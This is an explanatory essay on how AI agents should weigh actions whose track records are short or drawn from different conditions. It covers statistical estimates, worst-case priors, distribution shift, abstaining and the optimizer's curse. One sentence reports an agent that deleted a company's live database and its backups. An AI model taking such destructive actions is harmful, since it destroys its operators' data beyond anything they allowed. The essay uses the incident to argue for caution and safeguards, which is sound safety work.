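# How AI agents should act when an action's track record is thin or unrepresentative

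## The choice between a familiar action and a little-tried one

An AI agent is a system that picks actions and carries them out, for instance by steering a robot or running commands on a company's computers. It must often choose between an action with a long history and one tried only a few times, or only in circumstances unlike the present ones. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have all studied this kind of choice, some of them long before such agents existed. The right choice depends largely on how much harm a mistake would do and whether the agent will get to choose again.

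Suppose an agent moves a company's customer records from one database to another every night, and each time it must choose between two tools. Tool A has succeeded in 340 of its 400 runs on live records, a rate of 85%. Tool B has succeeded in all six of its runs, but each was on a small test file.

Two versions of this case have the same counts but differ in the harm a failure does. In version one, a failed run does no harm and the agent repeats it. In version two, a failed run destroys the records it was moving, and nobody has a backup. Tool A is familiar but not safe in version two, because it would destroy a batch about every seventh night. The agent then badly needs the further option of leaving the records where they are.

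The case is simplified but plausible. For *RATED*, Chen and Liao (2026) gathered 5,172 tools from four platforms for building agents. Many of the tools do much the same thing, so an agent cannot tell from the descriptions alone which will work. Their system therefore keeps a running score for each tool, based on its past successes and failures. A new or rarely used tool has no such history, so the system computes a starting score from its catalogue entry, using how well the name fits the description, how credible the source is, and how good the documentation looks. After each run, the system learns the outcome only for the tool it ran. *Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance* (2026) describes an agent that instead reads written guidance drawn from past runs. The guidance for an inventory-management tool includes a success rate of 71.55%. If the agent compared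 tools only by such percentages, B, at 100%, would rank above A.

### Thin records and unrepresentative ones

That ranking can go wrong in two ways. First, a tool that succeeded exactly as often as A would still get through six runs in a row with probability 0.85⁶, or about 38%, so B's perfect record is only weak evidence that B is better. Second, six successes don't show what happens when B fails. A has failed 60 times and its operators know what that looks like, whereas B might stop cleanly or might corrupt everything it touches. A record is *thin* when it has too few trials to establish how often the action succeeds or how badly it can fail.

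All six of B's runs used small test files, but tonight's decision depends on B's success rate on live customer records. The difference hardly matters if the two success rates are close. But if B loads each file into memory whole and the live files don't fit, B will succeed on every test file and fail on every live one. A track record is *unrepresentative* when its conditions, or the way somebody selected its entries, differ from the case at hand. B's track record would also be unrepresentative if whoever compiled it had left out the runs that crashed.

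Suppose the operators run B on another 594 small test files and every run succeeds. B now has 600 successes in 600 runs, which is a longer record than A's and no longer a thin one for small files. If p(live) is written as p(test) plus a gap, the new runs give a precise estimate of p(test) but no information about the gap, because a tool that runs out of memory on live files would have passed all of these tests. To learn about the gap, the operators need a different kind of evidence. They could run B on a file of the live size filled with invented customers, or read B's code to find out whether file size makes any difference to it.

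Sample size is an incomplete measure of how well somebody knows the odds. Ellsberg (1961) observed in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that a person can have plenty of information and still have little confidence in any estimate, if the information's reliability or relevance is in doubt or if parts of it conflict.

Safety engineers deal with this by counting results separately for each set of conditions. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count a self-driving system's successes and failures within an "operational slice". Their example is city driving by day on dry roads, at a junction with signals, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with a particular version of the software. A different speed range would be a different slice. Counted this way, B has six runs in the slice "small test file"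 and none in the slice "live customer records".

Any record becomes thin if it is divided finely enough. A's 400 nights go back more than a year, and if the company changed its record format last month, perhaps only thirty of them belong to the present slice. Somebody has to judge which differences matter, because the counts alone do not show which ones do. A tester can put that judgement in writing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) asks for test plans that reflect the data, tools, people and consequences of failure in the agent's actual setting, and that state which likely failures each test may miss. For B's six runs, the plan could simply state that none used a file of the live size.

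The problem with B is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases that an agent or a record has covered and the cases that now arise. It can affect the agent as well as the tool. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of a coffee-making robot trained only on uncluttered counters that then finds a vase in its way. The robot's training is consistent with breaking the vase being bad, good or unimportant, and more training on uncluttered counters wouldn't settle which is true.

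### Known odds, unknown odds and the value of trying

Economists use *risk* to mean uncertainty about an outcome whose probabilities are known. A comes close to this on an ordinary night, if its conditions have held steady. Nobody knows whether tonight's run will fail, but the odds are about 15 in 100. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, and B on live records is a clear example. The distinction is usually traced to Frank Knight's 1921 work, although he drew it a little differently. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) explains that Knight asked whether there was an objective basis for measuring the probability, and that he expected people without one to form an estimate and act on it anyway.

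Some people prefer known odds to comparable unknown ones, a preference called *ambiguity aversion*. Ellsberg's imagined bets on urns of coloured balls are the standard illustration. It is easy to mistake an ordinary judgement about the odds for ambiguity aversion. An operator who picks A over the less-tried B because they think B will probably fail on large files is making such a judgement. They would be averse to ambiguity only if they thought B just as likely to succeed and still preferred A because its success rate is better known.

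Caution about B also has a drawback that a single night does not reveal, because a 401st run of A teaches the agent nothing about B. If the agent runs B on live records tonight, it may move the records, and it will certainly get its first evidence about p(live). *Exploration* means choosing an action partly for what its outcome will teach, and *exploitation* means choosing whatever looks best on present evidence. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, stress that each decision does both at once, and that nobody can learn about options they do not try. Computer scientists call the simplest form of this repeated choice a bandit problem, after the slot machine.

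To compare ways of handling it they use *regret*, the reward an agent loses over a period compared with a stated better policy. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, who study an agent that can either act or do nothing, define it over T rounds as

Reg(T) = Σ [ max r(xₜ, y) − r(xₜ, yₜ) ], summed over t = 1, …, T.

Here xₜ is the situation the agent meets in round t, yₜ is the action it takes, r is the reward, and the maximum is taken over all the actions y open to it. In version one, each failed run counts as a loss of 1. If B's true rate on live records were 95%, each night with A would add 0.10 to the expected regret, and thirty nights would add up to three failed runs. If B's true rate were 60%, the same month with A would involve no regret, and each night spent trying B would add 0.25. The agent cannot work out its own regret because it does not know B's rate, so the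 measure is used to judge a rule of choice from outside.

An agent's measured performance also depends on the policy it is compared with. Plaut compares an agent with its adviser if it has one, and with the best possible policy if it doesn't. The same agent could do well by one standard and poorly by the other.

Two broad attitudes to a gap in the evidence recur in this work. *Optimism* ranks actions by the best value the evidence still allows. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes this as identifying all the environments consistent with the data so far and using the most favourable one to guide action. Six clean runs are consistent with B being nearly perfect, so an optimistic agent runs B. *Pessimism* ranks actions by the worst value the evidence still allows. B may be far worse than 85%, so a pessimistic agent runs A in version one,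 and in version two it may well run neither. Liaw and Plaut point out that optimism assumes later gains can offset early mistakes, which is a fair assumption in version one.

Neither optimism nor pessimism corrects for an unrepresentative record. Suppose the agent treats B's 600 clean test runs as if they were live ones. By ordinary statistical standards, B's lowest plausible success rate is then above 99%, so a pessimistic agent runs B as readily as an optimistic one. Pessimism helps only if the agent also considers the possibility that live files behave differently from test files.

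### Failures that nothing makes good

An *irreparable error* is a mistake whose cost later good performance cannot make up. Liaw and Plaut give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot compensate for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards. Plaut prefers "irreparable" to "irreversible" because some errors that nobody can reverse are still open to adequate repair. Deleting a batch of records is like that if a good backup exists. So a backup would turn version two into something close to version one, provided that the failure could not reach the backup too. (The agent that deleted the software company PocketOS's live database in 2026 deleted the backups with it, according to the founder's account in ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds AI agent deletes company database*.)

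Some designers build finer distinctions between actions into the agent's controls. *CASEL* (2026) classifies an agent's actions as read, reversible, compensable or irreversible, and the class determines which precautions are available. The agent may rehearse a reversible change in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where mistakes do no damage. It may never rehearse an irreversible commitment this way, but it can ask a person to approve one.

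To *abstain* is to take a safe default action, such as doing nothing, instead of the uncertain one. In Liaw and Plaut's model, abstaining always earns zero, and the agent learns nothing about what acting would have earned. If the agent leaves the customer records alone tonight, it will know no more about B in the morning. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues for a more useful pause, in which the agent stops before the next step, says what is missing, and then asks a question, runs a single limited check or hands the task over. Here the agent would report that B has never handled a file this large and ask for a trial at full size.

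The agent might also ask a *mentor*, a person or trusted policy that can choose for it. In this company, the database administrator is the natural choice. Proposals differ in how much they expect of a mentor. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) requires only that the mentor know a safe action, not that it recognise every catastrophic one. Under that requirement, the administrator doesn't need to know whether B breaks on large files, as long as she knows one way to move them that doesn't.

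### Three questions and three kinds of evidence

The most immediate question is which action to take now, given the two actions' track records and how bad a failure would be. A good answer for version one may be a bad one for version two.

An agent that starts out wary of B should presumably relax eventually if B keeps succeeding on live records, but it is unclear how soon. Ten nights without a failure might be enough, or even a hundred might be too few, and the number may depend on how much a single failure would destroy.

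An agent also needs a way to tell whether the record applies at all. Plaut divides his own research between detecting unfamiliar situations and deciding how to act in them. Detection arguably has to come first, since an agent that does not notice the change in file size will not know to be careful about it.

Proof, experiment and observation can each help with this choice. A proof establishes what a rule of choice guarantees in every setting that meets its assumptions, including settings nobody has tested. Whether the guarantee applies then depends on whether the assumptions hold. Liaw and Plaut, for instance, assume that similar situations bring similar rewards, meaning that the rewards for acting in any two situations differ by at most a fixed constant times the distance between the situations. This fits a tool that gets gradually less reliable as files grow, but not one that works perfectly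 up to its memory limit and then wipes the disk, unless the constant is too large to be useful. No theorem can establish which of these two kinds of tool B is.

In an experiment, a researcher can show an agent the same two records, change only how bad a failure would be, and see whether the agent chooses differently. But the researcher picks the tasks, often simulates the damage, and can easily change two things at once by accident. Plaut acknowledges this problem in a study in which he and his colleagues told language-model agents (language models that act through tools) that they could quit a task. The instructions may also have made the agents more alert to safety in general, so the study cannot separate the effect of being allowed to quit from the effect of being reminded about safety.

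Observing deployed systems provides evidence from situations with real stakes, including failures that no experimenter thought to design, but it usually doesn't show what would have happened under a different action. Salako and Muhammad discuss a monitor that can make a self-driving car brake. A safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary, so somebody has to reconstruct from the logs what would have happened without it. The same difficulty arises whenever the night agent abstains, because the records are intact in the morning but the log doesn't show what B would have done to them.

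## What statistics can conclude from a short record

B has only six runs, and they all used the wrong kind of file. The standard formulas account for the small number of runs but not for the wrong files, so suppose for now that B's six runs were on live batches like tonight's. What can we infer about its success rate from six successes and no failures?

### An average from six runs

Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, worked out an answer in the 18th century. He treated the unknown success rate p as equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A starting belief of this kind is a *prior*, and statisticians call this flat one the uniform prior. For any given p, the probability of a particular sequence with s successes in n runs is pˢ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ˢ. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of data, then weights each value of p in proportion to that probability. The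 chance that the next run succeeds is the average of p under those weights:

P(next run succeeds) = ∫ p · pˢ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp ÷ ∫ pˢ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

For whole numbers a and b, the integral of pᵃ(1−p)ᵇ over this range equals a! b! / (a+b+1)!. The top line is therefore (s+1)! (n−s)! / (n+2)! and the bottom line is s! (n−s)! / (n+1)!. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves

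P(next run succeeds) = (s+1)/(n+2).

This is the *rule of succession*. It amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record before taking the ratio. It gives 341/402, or about 0.848, for A and 7/8, or 0.875, for B. B loses its perfect score but still ranks above A, which has 400 runs.

B's true success rate is much less certain than A's. By the same calculation, there is a 5% chance that A's rate is below about 82% and a 5% chance that B's is below 65%. An agent choosing a tool for one night in version one should still run B, because its expected loss depends only on the average. In version two, the average failure rate alone is too high. At 12.5%, it would destroy a batch about every eighth night, so the agent should presumably leave the records alone whichever tool has the better average.

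### What a clean record rules out

Where a failure is very costly, an upper limit on the failure rate is often more useful than an average. If a tool fails at rate f, it gets through n independent runs without a failure with probability (1−f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Any tool with a failure rate above this limit would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record. When n is large, the limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the *rule of three*.

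| Clean runs, n | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Shortcut, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

B's perfect record is thus compatible, at this level, with a tool that fails on more than a third of nights.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that B's failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 39%. Suppose B came from a catalogue of 100 tools, of which 95 fail half the time and five never fail. Each bad tool has a 1 in 64 chance of six clean runs, so on average about 1.5 of them would pass, along with all five good ones. A tool that has passed therefore has about a 23% probability of being one that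 fails half the time. To turn the test result into a probability about B, one needs a prior, which here is how common bad tools were to begin with.

### Where the prior comes from

The Beta family is a convenient choice of prior for a success rate. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior has the same effect as adding *a* successes and *b* failures to the record, so the estimate after *s* successes in *n* trials becomes (*s* + *a*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*). Laplace's uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is also common, and some regulatory guidance suggests it, according to Zhao and colleagues.

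An operator could also base the prior on the record of similar tools. If those tools have succeeded about 85% of the time, and the operator gives that record the weight of twenty runs, the prior is Beta(17, 3). If they have succeeded only 60% of the time, and the operator gives their record the weight of ten runs, the prior is Beta(6, 4).

| Prior | Estimate for A (340 of 400) | Estimate for B (6 of 6) |
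|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.848 | 0.875 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 0.849 | 0.929 |
| Similar tools at 85%, Beta(17, 3) | 0.850 | 0.885 |
| Similar tools at 60%, Beta(6, 4) | 0.844 | 0.750 |

A's estimate barely moves, because 400 runs outweigh any of these priors. B's estimate ranges from 0.75 to 0.93, and under the last prior it drops below A's. Changing only the prior, from the uniform one to the last one, raises the probability that B's true rate is below 85% from 32% to 82%.

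The tools similar to B could be other database tools, other tools by the same developer, or, if B loads whole files into memory, other tools that do the same. Each group may have a different success rate, and deciding which group to use is the *reference-class problem*. Chen and Liao's starting score for an untried tool has this problem too, since somebody has to decide that good documentation is the similarity that matters.

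Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discuss the same difficulty for software in aircraft and power plants. An engineer who judges a new product by older ones may have seen too few of them, and may be wrong to group the new product with them. They say there is no convincing way to measure, for example, how similar building a system that lands an aircraft automatically is to building one that carries the pilot's commands electronically. Even if the products are similar, the evidence is usually slight. They apply the rule of succession to development methods. If a method has produced n adequate products in n attempts, the chance that the next one is adequate is (n+1)/(n+2). Six adequate products out of six would leave a 1 in 8 chance that the seventh is inadequate.

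There is no formula for choosing the right class, but an agent can at least repeat the calculation with several defensible classes and check whether its decision changes. For B the decision does change, so six runs alone are too few to determine it.

### Disasters too rare to test for

With a uniform prior, the chance that n clean runs are followed by m more is (n+1)/(n+m+1). After six clean runs, B has a 50% chance of getting through the next seven. Littlewood and Strigini derive the equivalent result for a system that runs continuously. An observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees the system run for t₀ hours without a failure should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀+t) of running another t hours without one. The system therefore has a 50% chance of doubling its failure-free time, however long that time has been.

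This is a serious problem when the tolerable failure rate is very low. One requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To expect, with even odds, a billion hours without a failure, an observer would first have to watch a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. Strong prior knowledge can substitute for testing, but then nearly all the confidence has to come from that knowledge. In one example, engineers who want even odds of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand essentially need to believe they have those odds before they start testing.

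Faster testing has helped less than one might hope. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that fast computers make very long simulated tests feasible. But it is then uncertain whether the test equipment and the program that judges each result can be trusted. An operator could run B on a million invented files overnight and still be unsure whether the checking script would notice a corrupted record.

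The best-known calculation of this kind concerns self-driving cars. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more often than human drivers. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If R is the chance of getting through a mile without a death and C is the confidence level, the required number of miles without a death is

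n = ln(1−C) / ln(R).

This is the formula behind the rule of three, solved for n. For 95% confidence, it gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A fleet in commercial service, such as Waymo's, can cover it sooner, but it carries the public while the evidence is still being collected.

The figure of 275 million miles also assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock estimate that it would take about 11 billion miles to show that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that their estimates in the billions use a normal approximation, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't apply to the 275 million, which comes from the exact formula.

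Common failures are much easier to study. The same formula requires only 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. For a tool like B, a few hundred runs could show how often it stops with an error, but would provide almost no information about the rate of a one-in-a-million disaster.

One response is to design the whole system so that it doesn't depend on such high reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants therefore also needed separate safety mechanisms.

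### Reasoning from the worst prior

Kalra and Paddock leave out everything that engineers know about a car before road testing. A full prior would include that knowledge, but it would also include details that nobody can justify, and when the data contain no failures, those details can decide the result. Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and other reliability researchers have developed a compromise called *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least favourable conclusion.

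Zhao and colleagues work through the case of deaths per mile. Suppose the developers aimed for a death rate g, and the assessor believes with probability θ that they achieved it. The assessor wants to show that the rate is no higher than some less demanding limit b. If no deaths occur in n miles, the worst prior puts all its weight on two points. It places the probability θ exactly at g, so that even a successful design is as dangerous as the stated belief allows. It places the remaining 1−θ just above b, where the car is barely unacceptable and a clean record is therefore least surprising. The assessor's confidence in the limit is then

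θ(1−g)ⁿ / [ θ(1−g)ⁿ + (1−θ)(1−b)ⁿ ].

Suppose the developers of a self-driving car aim for a death rate one hundredth of the human rate. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that they reached this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who starts out only 10% sure needs 476 million. The classical formula gives 275 million.

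The smaller figure is enough because those 69 million miles only have to raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%. The initial 90% came from the design and the checks made before road testing. The method makes cautious assumptions about whatever the assessor left unstated, but it accepts the stated beliefs as given, so it doesn't correct the 90% if that was too high. It can also require much more driving. After a single death, the assessor who started at 90% needs 3.88 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion with a uniform prior.

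How much a short record supports can depend heavily on details of the prior that look harmless. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for the chance that software will handle its next m tasks without failing. With a uniform prior on the failure rate, 4,602 clean tasks (tasks without a failure) are enough to justify a 99% chance that the next 46 will also be clean. The paper then keeps only the probabilities that this prior assigns to three ranges of the failure rate, with boundaries at one in a million and one in 10,000. Under the worst prior that matches those three probabilities, the same conclusion requires 46,861 clean tasks. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how the uniform prior spreads its probability within each range, which an assessor would rarely have grounds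 to defend.

Their 2026 paper concerns records that do not distinguish one kind of failure from another. A monitor in a self-driving car can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing real danger. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. If the assessor knows which kind of error it was, and has reason to think both kinds are possible, restoring the earlier confidence takes about 10 trillion more correct decisions. That is roughly a thousand times as many as the worst-case calculation requires when the log records only "one failure", so leaving out the type of failure made a supposedly cautious calculation optimistic. Operators who log B's failures should therefore record whether B stopped cleanly or damaged the data.

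### What every formula assumes

The basic calculations above assume that the trials are independent, with the same chance of failure each time, and that they come from the conditions in which the system will be used. Neither assumption is safe for B. If its six runs all used the same file, and it does the same thing with that file each time, the operators have made only one trial, and the 95% limit on B's failure rate is 95%.

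Doubt about independence can lower confidence as well as slow its growth. In a further calculation, Salako and Muhammad let the outcome of one trial affect the next and assume the assessor has some doubt that the trials are independent. As clean trials accumulate, the worst-case confidence first rises, then falls, eventually approaching zero. This happens because a long spell of easy conditions can produce a long clean run from an unreliable system, and the longer the run, the more plausible that explanation becomes relative to the system being good.

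The formulas are still a useful check on overclaiming. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that testing a claim under the best possible conditions, where all the evidence is certainly relevant, shows how overoptimistic the claim is. If six ideal trials cannot rule out a failure rate of 39%, six trials of doubtful relevance cannot establish that B is safe.

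Reliability also depends on the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more miles a self-driving car needs when its operator moves it to a new city. Their 90% assessor has seen 69 million miles without a death in the first city. If the assessor is certain that the car is no more dangerous in the second, the old miles count in full and the car needs no new ones. With 99% confidence, the car needs about 19 million further miles in the new city, again without a death. With 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than twice the first city's total. B's operators know that it has never handled a file of the live size, so they would have trouble defending even 80% confidence that it is no more dangerous in live use.

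## Why a long record can still mislead

More runs will fix a thin record but may not fix an unrepresentative one. Suppose the company finds a third tool, C, which has moved 1,000 live batches at other firms and succeeded with 980 of them. By the usual formulas, the operators can be 95% confident that C's success rate at those firms is above 97%. C may still be a poor choice tonight, because the company's batches may differ from the ones at those firms.

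### A different mix of cases

Of C's 1,000 batches, 980 were easy and 20 were hard. C succeeded with 970 of the easy ones (99%) and 10 of the hard ones (50%). If half of this company's batches are hard, C's success rate here will be about

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.745.

C works exactly as it did before, but it now fails on about one night in four instead of one in fifty.

If the operators know which of the old batches were hard, they can correct for the mix. *Importance weighting* weights each past case by how common its kind is now divided by how common it was in the record. An easy batch gets a weight of 0.5/0.98, or about 0.51, and a hard one gets 0.5/0.02, or 25. The weighted success rate is (970 × 0.51 + 10 × 25)/1,000, which gives the same 74.5%.

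The correction costs precision, because half of the answer now depends on 20 batches. The usual measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*, which *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide to analysing gravitational-wave data, traces to Kish in 1965. If each weight w is first divided by the sum of all the weights, the formula is

effective sample size = 1 / Σ w².

For C this comes to about 78, so the 1,000 runs are worth roughly 78 runs on the new mix.

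That figure is only a rule of thumb. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) point out in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that the formula uses only the weights, not the quantity being estimated, so the result can be high even when the estimate is badly biased. A direct calculation for C gives about 61 runs, because nearly all the uncertainty is about the hard batches. Ten successes in 20 are compatible with a success rate from 27% to 73%, which puts C's rate on the new mix between about 63% and 86%.

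Weighting also assumes that C does as well on each kind of batch as it did before. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes *subpopulation shift*, a change in the mix of groups, from *concept shift*, a change in the rule that links a case to its outcome. It warns that people often name the shift without checking whether the part they treat as stable has stayed the same. If this company's hard batches are harder than the old ones and C succeeds with only 30% of them, its true rate is 64.5%, but weighting the old record will still give 74.5%.

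### Cases the record does not contain

If none of C's 1,000 batches had been hard, the weight for a hard batch would be 0.5 divided by zero, and there would be no hard batches to apply it to. Statisticians say such a record lacks *coverage*, or *support*. B's record has this problem with live files, and so does the test record of an AI system that behaves differently in use than under test.

The danger is that a standard method may return an answer anyway. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, study systems that learn a new policy from the logs of an old one, as a film recommender might. The usual estimate of the new policy's reward is

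R̂(π) = (1/n) Σ [ π(yᵢ|xᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ|xᵢ) ] rᵢ.

Here rᵢ is the reward that followed action yᵢ in situation xᵢ. The fraction is the probability that the new policy π would take that action, divided by the probability that the old policy π₀ took it. An action that the old policy never took does not appear in the log, so it adds nothing to the sum, as if its reward were zero.

In their example, rewards run from −1 (worst) to 0 (best). A good policy actually earns −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. Suppose 60% of the bad policy's choices are actions missing from the log, each earning −1. The estimate leaves out that −0.6 and scores the bad policy at −0.1, the same as the good one, even if the log is infinitely long.

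Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies. The system can refuse every action that the log lacks, fill the gaps with predicted rewards, or limit how often the new policy may take unlogged actions. They found the limit particularly effective. If the night agent refused, it would never run B on live records, and so never learn how it performs on them. If it used predictions, it would have to guess p(live) from p(test), which is the original problem. With a limit, it might run B on one live batch in twenty, which is reasonable in version one but could still destroy a batch in version two.

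Another common fix is to drop cases that have no counterpart in the record. *DOLCE* (2025) notes that this typically changes the population the estimate describes. A trimmed estimate for B would be a good estimate only of how B handles small files.

### Picking the option that looks best

The way an agent uses its records can also mislead it. Suppose it has 100 options, each truly worth 0, and measures each one once with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest measurement will be about 2.5 on average. Each measurement is unbiased, but the agent picks the option with the largest positive error, so it expects about 2.5 and gets 0. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

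With three worthless options, the average disappointment is 0.85. It is smaller when the options' true values differ, because luck then has less effect on which option wins. In a correction to their paper (2007), Smith and Winkler give 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. Their original simulation gave only 0.22 for the one-standard-deviation case.

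The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that choosing the option with the highest measurement isn't necessarily a bad decision. If all the measurements are equally noisy, that option is still the best bet. But the agent expects too much from it, which matters when the agent compares it with an alternative that wasn't among the measured options, such as leaving the records alone. If running an option costs 1, the agent will run a worthless one because it expects to gain 1.5.

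The remedy is *shrinkage*, which means pulling each measurement towards the average for options of that kind. If the true values have mean m and standard deviation τ, the errors have standard deviation σ, and both follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is

m + [ τ² / (τ² + σ²) ] × (measurement − m).

The next table applies this to the best of 100 options, with m = 0 and σ = 1. On average, the corrected estimate equals the chosen option's true value.

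| Spread of true values, τ | Best measurement, on average | Multiplier | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

Shrinkage can change the choice when some measurements are noisier than others. A commenter on the post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. Nine have very noisy labels ranging from 36 to 60, and the tenth has a nearly exact label of 50. The box labelled 60 looks best, but the nine noisy boxes each hold 45 coins. A thin record is like a noisy label, so its estimate should move further towards the average than a long record's, as B's did under the Beta priors.

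Another commenter on the same post objects that it isn't obvious which prior to use. With 100 options, the data can help, because if the measurements vary no more than their errors would explain, the options probably differ very little. With only two tools, the agent has almost nothing to estimate the spread from and faces the reference-class problem again.

### Dropping the option that looks worst

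Suppose an option pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, so its true value is 0. An agent tries it once. After a loss, the agent never tries it again, and after a win, it tries once more. The agent estimates the option's value as the average payoff it has seen.

| First trial | Second trial | Probability | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | None | 1/2 | −1 |
| Win | Loss | 1/4 | 0 |
| Win | Win | 1/4 | +1 |

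The average estimate is −0.5 + 0 + 0.25 = −0.25. An agent that starts with good luck tries again, and the later trial tends to pull its estimate back towards the truth, but one that starts with bad luck stops, so its estimate stays wrong. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which burned itself on a hot stove lid and then avoided even cold ones.

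This can happen even if the agent never drops the option altogether. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is positive but only one more if it is negative. The payoffs have a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An early average of +1 shrinks to about 0.17 on average, because ten new samples dilute it, but an early average of −1 shrinks only to about −0.67. Across many learners, the mean final average is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up with an average below zero.

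Careful Bayesian learners do better. Denrell proves that their beliefs are correct on average, but when payoffs and priors are bell-shaped, most of these learners end up rating the option below its prior average, while a minority rate it well above.

Standard methods for choosing under uncertainty produce the same bias. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that the observed average for every option tends to be too low, or at best correct, if the chooser meets two conditions. An option's higher average must never make the chooser less likely to pick it, and the results of an option the chooser passes over must not affect its choice among the rest. In the paper's smallest example, a chooser tries two options once each and gives the third trial to whichever did better. If both options truly succeed half the time, each will appear to succeed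 about 44% of the time on average. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) reports the same downward bias in simulations of upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling, two well-known methods that deliberately explore.

Exploration reduces the problem. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, the bias in the best option's estimate soon disappeared under a method that gives extra credit to rarely tried options, but persisted under one that always picked the highest average. Poorer options could remain underrated under both methods. One simple correction is to keep some outcomes out of the choice and base the estimate on those.

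If a company runs many copies of an agent and each copy decides from its own experience, the company can also avoid the bias by pooling the raw outcomes. In the two-trial example, 100 independent agents would make about 150 trials with a total payoff of about 0, so the pooled payoffs are not biased. Averaging the agents' estimates creates the bias because it gives a single unlucky trial as much weight as two trials.

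In version one, the night agent gains little by dropping B after a single failed run and could lose months of better service. In version two, it may have good reason to accept the bias, because finding out whether the failure was bad luck could mean losing another batch of records. But it should then note that it stopped after one failure. If it records a chance failure as a general lesson, it may keep avoiding B even after somebody has made a backup.

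### Disasters and failures that leave no trace

A record can also mislead when the most important event has not happened yet. Suppose a tool earns 1 on a normal run, but one run in 500 causes a loss of 1,000. Its true average is 0.998 − 2, or about −1 per run. The chance that 100 runs include no disaster is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%, so about four in five operators with a record of that length will see an average of +1 for a tool that loses money. The rest will see an average of −9 or worse and think the tool is far more harmful than it is. Operators in the first group could use the rule of three to work out that the failure rate could be as high as 3%, but they could not learn this from the average payoff alone.

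The conditions in this example never change. Plaut makes the same distinction, separating failures caused by distribution shift from those that were possible in training but too rare for anyone to see. More runs under the training conditions would eventually reveal the rare failures.

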